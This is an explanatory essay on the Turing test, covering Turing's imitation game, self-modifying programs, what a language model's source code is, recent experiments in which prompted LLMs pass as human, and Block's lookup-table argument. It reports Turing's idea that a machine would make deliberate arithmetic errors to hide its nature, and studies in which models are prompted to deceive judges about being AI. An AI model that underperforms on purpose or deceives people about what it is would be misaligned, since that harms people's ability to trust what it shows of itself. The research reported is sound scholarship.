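# The Turing test, machine understanding, and programs that know and rewrite their own source code

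## The Turing test and what counts as a program's source code

The Turing test is a proposal for judging whether a machine can think. A judge holds a written conversation with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he called it the imitation game. The paper also has a few sentences about machines that work on their own programs, which touch on what a program can know about its own source code and what happens when it rewrites that code to do better. All of this depends on what Turing took success in the game to show, and on what "source code" means when the program is a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

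### The imitation game

Turing began with a parlour game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. A tries to mislead C, and B tries to help. They communicate by teleprinter so that C can't judge by their voices. Turing then replaced A with a machine and asked whether C would answer wrongly as often as before.

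In the Turing test as it is now usually described, a judge has to tell a machine from a person. The machine tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the judge. They communicate in writing to separate "the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man", so the machine isn't penalized for lacking skin or a voice. The machine may also deceive the judge. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before answering 105621, though the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he argues that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, reprints a 1952 BBC radio discussion in which Turing also allowed the machine to make spelling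 mistakes and the judge to ask or assert anything.

Turing never settled on a single protocol. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, counts three versions of the game: a 1948 version in which the judge plays chess against a program and a person, the conversational game of 1950, and a version from the 1952 broadcast in which each member of a jury questions one hidden player. Some of these hidden players are human, which keeps a cautious jury from answering "machine" every time. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four pairings of players A and B in the 1950 paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Some commentators have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, since Turing later gives B's part to a man. On his account, the man-and-woman game sets the baseline, and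 the machine does well if judges misidentify it as often as they misidentify the man in that game.

### The forecast for the year 2000

In the most quoted sentence about the game, Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. He therefore expected the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, to be at least 30%. If the judge guessed at random, the win rate would be about 50%.

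People have often taken the 30% in Turing's forecast for a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Turing Test* distinguishes the test from the forecast and treats the time limit, the percentage and the number of exchanges as adjustable. Proudfoot points out that Turing did not say how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play. Commentators still disagree about the scoring, and the choice of scoring method can change the result. Suppose that judges mistake the man for the woman in 40% of parlour games, and mistake a certain machine for the human in 35% of theirs. The machine has met the forecast, but it has fooled the judges less often than the man did and less often than if they had guessed at random.

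Turing also gave a much later date. When the mathematician Max Newman remarked in the 1952 discussion that a match "with no questions barred" must be a long way off, Turing answered "at least 100 years". The two dates are compatible because five minutes with an average interrogator is plainly an easy version of the game. Gonçalves doubts that the 30% was meant as a measurement. Two sentences later, Turing predicts that by the century's end one will be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and Gonçalves takes the percentage to express the same cultural change in round numbers. This helps explain why the two predictions appear together. But Turing also gave a storage figure and a time limit, which a purely rhetorical prediction would not require, and he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting and "then doing the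 experiment described".

### A definition, a piece of evidence, or a replacement

Turing's text doesn't support reading his test as a definition of intelligence. He called it a "criterion", and on the radio he said "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". Several listeners complained to the BBC that he hadn't given one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Many readers have still taken him to be defining intelligence, including the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956. Copeland quotes later writers who call the test an "operational" definition, one that fixes a word's meaning by a procedure for applying it. If they were right, a single imaginable machine that passed without thinking would refute his proposal, because a definition has to hold in every possible case.

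One can instead treat a pass as evidence. Turing compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he gave the example of questioning a machine about its own sonnet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, success over many long games against skilled judges should raise confidence in a machine's intelligence a good deal, while success in one short game against a novice should hardly raise it. Later findings can also overturn a result, for instance if a person turns out to have been operating the machine by remote control.

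The third reading takes Turing literally when he says at the start that he will "replace" the question of whether machines can think, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". On a strict version of this view, there is nothing left to ask once we know how the machine played. Turing himself was less strict. He conceded that opinions would differ about the substitution, and he spent nearly half the paper answering objections to thinking machines. A milder version, which Proudfoot calls the response-dependence view, makes the judge's reaction part of what thinking is, so a machine counts as thinking when the people who play against it respond to it as a thinker. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) likewise connects the judge's role with Turing's 1948 remark that the idea of intelligence is "emotional rather than mathematical". But panels differ, so unless the milder version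 specifies whose reactions matter, the same machine might count as thinking with one panel and not with another.

The reading of the Turing test as a definition of thinking can be dropped. "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" gives mixed support to the other two readings, that passing is evidence of thinking and that the game replaces the question of whether machines think. Whether passing shows understanding is an open question only if passing is evidence, because on the replacement reading there is no further fact for a pass to reveal. Turing's comparison of the game with a viva voce, or oral exam, suggests that he thought there was such a fact.

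Turing did not think that failing the test revealed anything. A man who pretended to be a computer would do badly, since slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. Similarly, a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and yet differ too much from a person to win. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but answered that it need trouble nobody if a machine does play satisfactorily. Passing is therefore sufficient for thinking but not necessary. Copeland compares passing to breathing spontaneously, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator is alive too. A machine that refused on principle to lie would also fail, however clever it was, because the question "Are you a machine?" would expose it. It remains disputed whether "passes, therefore thinks" is a logical truth or only a reliable rule in the actual world.

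"Thinking" can refer to intelligence, understanding, consciousness or self-awareness, and later arguments depend on distinguishing them. Intelligence is the ability to do well at a wide range of tasks that require thought. Understanding is a grasp of what words or a subject are about, not just the ability to produce the words, as a parrot can. Consciousness is felt experience, so a conscious being feels pain and pleasure rather than merely signaling them. Self-awareness is having a correct picture of oneself and being able to use it as a picture of oneself.

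The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing quotes at length, conflated several of these when he demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and "not only write it but know that it had written it". Feeling the emotions requires consciousness, while knowing that it wrote the sonnet requires self-awareness, and it is not obvious that the two must occur together. For example, an operating system keeps an accurate list of the programs it is running, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything.

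### Programs that sit in the same store as their data

A program is a list of instructions, and data are what the instructions work on. Turing explained the difference using the example of a human clerk who follows a book of rules to calculate with pencil and paper. In a digital computer, a store replaces the paper, an executive unit carries out the individual operations, and a control ensures that the instructions are followed in the right order. The book of rules becomes a "table of instructions", which occupies part of the store.

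In Turing's example, the instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and to put the result back in 4302, might be written as 6809430217, where the final 17 stands for the operation. Each compartment of the imagined machine's store holds ten digits, so the instruction fits in one. Because the instruction is stored as a number, the machine can alter it like any other number.

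Engineers call this arrangement a stored program. Copeland traces the idea to the universal machine in Turing's 1936 paper, a single machine that can do the work of any other if its memory holds the right instructions. Operators of the earliest electronic computers, Colossus (1943) and ENIAC (1945), had to set plugs and switches for each new job. The first working electronic computer with a stored program ran at Manchester in June 1948.

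Newman described on the radio how such a machine could rewrite its own instructions. The programmer gives it a chess problem in which White must force mate in two moves, and an instruction to pick a first move at random. The machine works out the consequences of its pick. If the move fails, it prints that the move is wrong and stops. If the move succeeds, it prints the solution and replaces the instruction "choose at random" with "Try B-Q5", the winning bishop move. On every later run it gives the answer immediately, although the programmer never knew it. Newman thought this "can fairly be called learning".

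Turing asked how a machine's rules can change if they are supposed to determine how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the rules that change in learning are of a "less pretentious kind" and are meant to hold only temporarily. In Newman's routine, the choice of move changes, but the rule for when to overwrite that choice does not. A report that a program has modified itself is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which rules changed and which rules governed the change.

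### The parts of a language model

For ordinary software, source code is the text that programmers write and edit and that other programs translate into machine instructions. It determines what the program does. A language model has such text too, but the text determines little of what the model does. PBS, explaining the release of Meta's LLaMa model in 2023, distinguished the "inference" code, which runs the model, from the weights, which encode what it learned in training. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them. The same inference code can produce fluent conversation or gibberish, depending on the weights.

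*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, sets out what developers must release for a model to count as open source. It describes a model as an architecture (the layout of the network), its parameters, including the weights, and the code for running it. It also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data, on the grounds that source code should come in the form best suited to making changes, and anyone who wants a thoroughly different model will want to train again. That is a sensible rule for a licence, but the running code and the weights are enough to determine what a program is and does, since together they fix how the model responds to any given input (apart from random choices among likely words). The training data explain how the weights came to be what they are. "Source code" will therefore mean the running code together with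 the weights.

A model's weights are an odd kind of source code. The running code uses them as data, numbers to multiply, but they determine most of the model's behaviour. In this they resemble Turing's table of instructions, except that no programmer wrote them and nobody can read them as rules.

The prompt and the scaffold also shape what a user sees. The prompt is the text a model receives while in use, including the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. The scaffold, or "harness", is the ordinary program around the model that supplies prompts, tools and memory. The scaffold is separate from the model, so its code can leak without the model. In March 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, mistakenly published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Headlines about leaked "source code" were about this product rather than Claude itself. Outsiders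 soon had copies of about 512,000 lines, according to VentureBeat (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the leak did not expose the model's weights, but that at least some of the product's abilities came from the harness, which directs the model's use of other software and provides guardrails.

What a model can ordinarily read and change differs from part to part.

| Part | Can the model read it? | Can the model change it? |
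|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, this is its input | In part: its own output joins the text it reads next |
| Scaffold | Only if it has access to the files or has met the code in training | Only if it has permission to edit the files |
| Running code | Usually not, unless someone supplies the text | Usually not |
| Weights | Not as text, though they act on every word it produces | Not by conversing; a training run or an edit to the stored file changes them |

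Some scaffolds are public. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line assistant under an open licence and has trained a model, GPT-5-Codex, specifically to work within it. With access to those files, a model can study its own scaffold as a programmer would. Its weights are harder to study because they are billions of unlabelled numbers, far more than the model can take in at once. So a coding assistant that edits its scaffold changes the larger system it belongs to, but the model at the centre keeps the same source code.

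### A machine as its own subject matter

Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and being "the subject of its own thought". Answering the last claim, he said, requires first showing that the machine has some thought with some subject matter. But he thought it natural to call an equation such as x² − 40x − 11 = 0 part of a machine's subject matter while the machine is solving it, and in this sense "a machine undoubtedly can be its own subject matter". He expected that machines would soon be able to help make up their own programs, predict the effects of changes to their own structure, and use the observed results of their own behaviour to modify their programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively".

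The objection was about thought, but Turing's reply is about operations, and he more or less admits that this is less than the objector asked for. The imitation game was supposed to help with the question of whether a machine that operates on an equation, or on itself, understands what it is operating on. To predict the effects of altering its own program, a machine also needs a representation of that program that is accurate enough to reason from. The phrase "some purpose" leaves open what the program is being improved for. The process becomes recursive self-improvement only if the purpose is to get better at improving programs and each gain helps to produce the next.

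Newman's chess routine shows that a program can rewrite part of its own code without any information about the rest. The routine observes the result of its own move and changes one of its own instructions, as Turing said a machine could. It needs only the location of that instruction, which the programmer has supplied. It would quickly fail the imitation game, and finding B-Q5 does not make it any better at finding the next move.

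## Which machines have passed and what their judges asked

Programmers have tried to win the imitation game for most of the time since 1950. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reported the first solid evidence that a machine had won the three-party form, where a judge questions a person and a machine at the same time. Jones and Bergen posted results from five-minute games in March 2025, and the journal PNAS published the study in May 2026 with added fifteen-minute games.

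Earlier experiments with language models mostly used an easier form, in which the judge talks to one hidden partner and says whether it is a person. The biggest was an online game called "Human or Not?", in which over 1.5 million people held two-minute chats. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. In this form a judge can call every partner human, so a machine's score depends partly on how trusting its judges are. In a three-party test, the judge has to choose between a person and a machine, so the judge can't call both human and can compare the two. Judges in earlier three-party tests had caught older language models more than 90% of the time.

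### The five-minute and fifteen-minute games

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants. Each person played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted with the human and the machine on a split screen, sending one message at a time of at most 300 characters. After five minutes the judge tried to pick the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The machine's replies were delayed, with longer delays for longer messages, so that the judge could not identify it by its speed. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

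The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords in a message and answers from templates. ELIZA served as a control, because judges who were guessing would have let it pass too.

The language models played with two kinds of prompt. The bare prompt told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also supplied the rules, recent news, and facts that the participants would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. The persona prompt added the character of a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o played only with the bare prompt.

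| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 185 of 254 (72.8%) |
| LLaMa, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 139 of 247 (56.3%) |
| LLaMa, bare prompt | 26.4% | 47.1% | 47 of 123 (38.2%) |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 27.7% | 42.1% | 50 of 141 (35.5%) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 31 of 133 (23.3%) |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 16.7% | 25.4% | 27 of 125 (21.6%) |

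With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real person significantly more often than chance in both groups, while LLaMa did so only among the online participants. With the bare prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group, although both are far more capable.

For the longer games, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new people from Prolific, who played 396 games of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant, but the judges could not pick out either language model. There was no bare-prompt condition, so it is unknown how the models would have done in fifteen-minute games without a persona.

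### The same games under different standards

GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt won 50 of its 141 games, so the judges were right in the other 91, or 64.5%. Turing forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, so GPT-4.5 passed by that standard even without a persona. It fell well short if the standard is parity with the human witnesses, which would mean winning about half its games. A fair coin tossed 141 times would nearly always come up heads between 59 and 82 times.

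Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. By that standard and Turing's lower one, the bare-prompt GPT-4.5 failed with student judges and passed with online participants, though its instructions were nearly the same for both groups. Students identified it correctly in 72% of games. Against the online participants it won 42%, which is close enough to half that the shortfall could be luck.

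ELIZA's results make Turing's figure look like a very low bar. The online participants were right about ELIZA 73% of the time in the five-minute games, so a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of the 70% Turing forecast for the year 2000.

Parity has its own weakness, since failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The fewer games an experimenter runs, the easier it is for a machine to pass. ELIZA's poor results show that the judges were paying attention, but don't make up for a small sample. GPT-4.5's result with the persona is stronger evidence because judges took it for the human significantly more than half the time. But that makes it odd to call the machine indistinguishable from a person, since somebody who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time.

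Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem in a chat, so if two people competed, one might well win more often. A machine that wins most of its games has matched the judges' idea of a person, or differed from their idea of an AI, more than most of its human opponents did. They concede that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. This seems right, and it means that a win rate depends partly on what judges currently expect of machines. An unchanged program could lose its advantage if people came to expect slang from it.

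### What the judges asked

Turing's sample questions were about sums, chess and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61%, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. They asked whether the witness was human in 19%, and checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the game's screen, in 13%. One game could include several kinds of question.

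Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. They were least often right when they asked about the weather or human experience. Jones and Bergen suggest that models have trained on so much writing about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that they can easily answer such questions. They don't claim that the strange messages caused the better verdicts. Few judges sent such messages, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Assigning the tactics to judges at random would test this.

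When judges explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons concerned style, such as a typo, and 23% concerned how the conversation flowed. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Judges were most accurate when they relied on how directly a witness dealt with questions or on what the witness didn't know. One judge wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Turing had expected the machine to hide its skill at arithmetic, but a language model also has to hide much of its general knowledge.

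The students judged more accurately than the online participants. They asked more logic and mathematics questions, while the online participants asked more about emotions and more often tried to get the witness to say something taboo. But the students were more accurate with every kind of question except one, so their choice of questions can't explain the whole gap. Jones and Bergen think shared background may have helped, since a student can check whether a witness knows the latest slang or where people eat lunch on campus. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student in more than two games out of three.

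ELIZA had a win rate of 23%. When Jones and Bergen read the conversations, they found that many judges had chosen ELIZA because it didn't behave as they thought an AI would. "I don't think AI would be so rude," one wrote. These judges had learned from modern chatbots to expect politeness, and ELIZA was too crude to be polite. Their choices came from that expectation rather than from the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities, which has long worried critics of the Turing test.

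### Other languages, groups and media

Other experimenters have since changed the language, the number of players and the person whom the machine has to imitate. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2. Di Maio and colleagues put people and models in chat rooms of four, where everyone was both player and judge. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the machine has to pass for a particular person in front of that person's friends.

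| Test | Format | Size | Result for human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-4.5 with persona | Person and machine side by side, 5 minutes | 254 games | Right in 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, GPT-5 with persona | The same, 15 minutes | 150 games | Right in 41% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Questions to both players in Finnish, no time limit | 36 games | 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |
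| Di Maio and colleagues | Group chat of four, 3 minutes | 17 people, 19 model agents | 72% accuracy |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | A friend and the machine imitating that friend | 20 rounds | Right in 13 |

The judges did no better than chance, although Segersven and Henttonen had expected the model to fail. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written standard, and Finns use AI heavily enough to know how it tends to write. In an earlier imitation game between social groups, even second-generation Finnish Somalis raised in the country had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

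Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 individual judgments by the kind of clue the judge relied on, and scored each kind from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right). Judgments based on language scored −0.35. Those based on what the judge knew about the limits and habits of language models scored highest, at 0.29, although there were only 24 of them. In 23 judgments, the judge gave colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and only two of these were correct. Language had been the most reliable clue in the earlier games between groups of people, because outsiders struggle with local speech, but ChatGPT 5.2 wrote colloquial Finnish well enough to mislead the judges.

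The Finnish result is weaker than it sounds, though. With only 33 decided verdicts, judges whose true accuracy was anywhere from about 35% to 67% could easily have produced a near-even split. That range includes the 64.5% accuracy of Jones and Bergen's judges against GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt, which counted as a failure for the model over 141 games. The Finnish software also gave the model the length of the human's answer and prompted it to match, which removed a clue that judges might have used.

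Message length was a strong clue in the chat rooms run by Di Maio and colleagues. People wrote about five words per message, while the models' messages were more than three times as long on average and had about half as many spelling mistakes. An answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and nobody else. Guessing would succeed one time in eight, so 72% is a good score. But the models were small and open, with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters against LLaMa's 405 billion in the San Diego study, so we can infer little from the experiment about how the best systems would do in a group.

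Wellyanto and colleagues first had groups of three friends play without a machine. One friend imitated another while the third tried to tell which of them was genuine, and the judges were right in only 17 of 30 rounds. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and anyone who tried to bypass the game with personal questions forfeited the prize. The game therefore tested whether judges could recognize a friend by manner rather than by shared memories.

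To have Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, impersonate the study's lead author, the researchers gave it his personality profile, a short autobiography, and relevant extracts from an archive of some 434,000 messages he had sent or received. Judges who knew him chose the machine over friends impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose him over the machine in 13 of 20. Neither figure differs significantly from chance. The machine may impersonate him as well as his friends do, but 10 rounds are too few to establish that.

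Speech seems to be harder for machines than the typed conversation Turing proposed. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a preliminary Turing test for spoken dialogue, human judges correctly classified about 73% of all the dialogues and 84% of those between a person and a machine.

Some tests leave out the questioning. Participants in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) judged finished online group discussions and picked out the human ones 61% of the time. They did worse against Meta's Llama 3 70B than against GPT-4o. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges across six tasks. According to a Harvard summary, these include captioning images, associating words, naming the objects in a scene, predicting where a person's eyes will move, and open conversation. The researchers conclude that AI systems are getting close to convincing imitation. However, imitating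 eye movements well doesn't show that a machine can hold up under a judge's questions, and a total across such tasks can't replace a win rate in conversation.

### Lay judges, short games and a borrowed character

One objection to Jones and Bergen's study is that its judges were amateurs. Jones and Bergen reply that no personal characteristic consistently predicted accuracy across their two groups, including how much people said they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. This is evidence that ordinary familiarity doesn't help, but experts might still do better, since a regular chatbot user is not an expert in exposing one. The judges also had little chance to learn from their mistakes because they received no feedback between rounds, and the study offered no reward for being right.

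There is some reason to think that the right experts would find more. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about human experience work badly. The likeliest explanation is that a climber knows what a real answer about fear on a rock face sounds like, whereas almost anything will do as an answer to a stranger's question about your weekend. (Models have also improved since then, so the climbers might not do as well today.)

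A study with fifteen-minute games partly answers the objection that five minutes is too short. The extra time helped judges against ELIZA, whose win rate among online participants fell from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's win rate also fell, from 65% to 56%, though a drop of that size could be chance. Judges in the five-minute study had been more accurate against LLaMa in longer games, but the number of messages made no difference in the fifteen-minute study. Ten more minutes were not enough for judges to identify LLaMa reliably, though these results don't rule out that an extra hour would be.

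The Finnish games probably don't settle this. Although they ran for 30 to 100 minutes, the players seem to have said less to each other than participants in the fifteen-minute study did. The Finnish judges asked each player a median of only five questions and spent part of the time answering someone else's questions, while conversations in the fifteen-minute study had a median of 22 messages.

The best-known rules for a harder test come from a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine would pass by 2029. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, spending two hours with each candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Luck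 could still play a large part, because if each judge tossed a coin, the computer would convince at least two of them half the time. But each judge would have eight times as long with the machine as in the longest San Diego games.

None of the tests in the table meets those conditions. Jones and Bergen cite the bet and leave games of an hour or more, and games with specially recruited experts in AI or psychology, to future work. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, also says expert judges have yet to be tried. The claim that language models pass the Turing test therefore rests on tests with lay judges and conversations of 15 minutes or less.

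The remaining objection is that people wrote the persona, so they deserve part of the credit for winning. Jones and Bergen answer that every program, ELIZA included, needs instructions from somebody, and that a model without any prompt would lose simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model, making the prompt unnecessary. These are good reasons to let a prompted model compete, but they don't show that the model could have worked out the persona by itself. Jones and Bergen accept that the failures with the bare prompt are significant. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's announcement of the study, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

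ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have been able to come up with a suitable persona itself. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model credible as the imitator. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who writes quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question and avoids balanced, textbook-like arguments. This character was much like the one that had worked in San Diego. The researchers used the prompt in every game and added only the instruction about length. They still had to ask for a persona, and a larger trial would need to compare this one with a bare prompt.

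The persona changed only the text at the start of GPT-4.5's input, not its source code. The system that passed the test was the model combined with a prompt.

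## Could a machine pass by looking up its answers?

The judges in all these games saw only text, and very different machinery can produce the same text. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block concluded from this that no ability to converse, however complete, is enough for intelligence. His argument relies on an imagined machine that only looks up what to type next. Nobody could build such a machine, and much of the dispute is about whether that matters to his argument.

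### Block's machine

Block starts with all the conversations that people could type in an hour. Their number is enormous but finite, because a typist can produce only so many characters in that time. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make these convincing, the programmers might answer throughout as one particular person would, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

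The machine stores the finished list. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of those. Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Shannon and McCarthy had sketched a similar machine in 1956 as an objection to Turing.

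McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the table must also store when to type each character, because Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott adds that the organizers must fix the length of the test in advance and that the judges must not compare notes, since they might notice that one table produced the replies in all their conversations.

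The argument itself is short:

1. For a test of any fixed length, there could be a look-up table machine that replies sensibly to whatever the judge types.
2. That machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. He directs it against the best behavioural definition of intelligence he can construct. A monkey at a typewriter might get through one conversation by luck, so the definition requires a capacity to respond sensibly to every possible question, including those nobody asks. A paralysed person, or someone who chooses to act stupid, still has that capacity. Block lets his opponents assume they can define "sensible" without relying on judges, who may be gullible.

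Block supports the second step by arguing that the machine only passes on other people's intelligence. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. He argues that not every program owes its intelligence to its programmers in this way, because a machine built to learn and solve problems would come up with its own replies, which the table never does.

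Block adds in a note, though, that the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, so his argument doesn't depend on who wrote the replies. He says the table lacks "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say exactly what that is. He doesn't require a machine to work as people do, and he would count Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent. Unlike the philosopher John Searle in his Chinese room argument, he doesn't claim that all symbol-processing programs lack understanding.

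McDermott doubts the second step. Suppose scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind and was as intelligent as a person. An automatic procedure could run through every possible hour of input and store the program's outputs in a table, without anyone thinking up a reply. McDermott argues that the table would be as intelligent as the program, though with a shorter lifespan, and that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the program.

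This is hard to accept, because the modelled mind would have done its reasoning while the procedure filled the table, leaving nothing to work out when a judge typed a question. But McDermott is right that Block's comparison of his machine's intelligence to a toaster's fits the small program that searches the table better than it fits the whole table.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. One obvious difference in behaviour is that the machine's table runs out at the end of the hour, while a person could carry on. Block replies that people can't carry on for ever either, since no human being could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

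### How large the table would have to be

Block himself raised the problem of size. He took an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and assumed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

Even a much shorter test would need a table too large to store. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, or one yes-or-no choice. A judge who types a thousand characters has therefore chosen among about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, possibilities, and the table needs an entry for each. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, estimates that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits. Even at one bit per entry, the table would exceed that limit by a factor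 of 10¹⁸¹.

The language models that have passed are tiny by comparison. At 16 bits each, the 405 billion parameters of LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, come to about 6.5 trillion bits. Each additional character the judge types doubles the number of entries in a complete lookup table, so a table of that size could cover only about 43 characters, roughly one short question.

| Store | Capacity in bits | Judge's text covered | Time at 200 words a minute |
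|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-3.1-405B's weights | 6.5 × 10¹² | 43 characters | 2.6 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 94 characters | 5.6 seconds |
| The universe, at 10¹²⁰ bits | 10¹²⁰ | 399 characters | 24 seconds |
| The universe, with one bit in every smallest meaningful volume of space | 5 × 10¹⁸³ | 610 characters | 37 seconds |

The ball and the most generous estimate for the universe come from calculations that accompany Shieber (2014), *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times larger in radius, the table would cover only 0.6 more seconds of conversation. Shieber also allows for the time signals need to cross such a store and bring back an answer, which lowers the limit from 37 seconds to about 27.

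### From some good answers to a general ability

One successful conversation doesn't prove that a machine could have handled others. A list of twenty replies is enough to reproduce any conversation with twenty replies in it, and a lookup table becomes impossibly large only if it must also cover all the conversations that never took place. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, addresses this problem with the interactive proof, an idea from computer science. A questioner becomes convinced of a claim by asking unpredictable questions that a bluffer could answer only by luck. A small chance of error always remains, but further questions reduce it very quickly.

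Shieber compares testing a machine to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch of unknown size. If three out of four darts land on red, the patch may still be small, but if 75 out of 100 do, it very probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, if a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of questions, its chance of doing well on more than 75% of a random sample is below about 1 in 500 for a sample of 100, and below about 1 in 10²⁷ for a sample of 1,000. A machine that keeps succeeding almost certainly has a general ability to respond sensibly, and no lookup table that fits in the universe could provide that ability for conversations of a minute or more.

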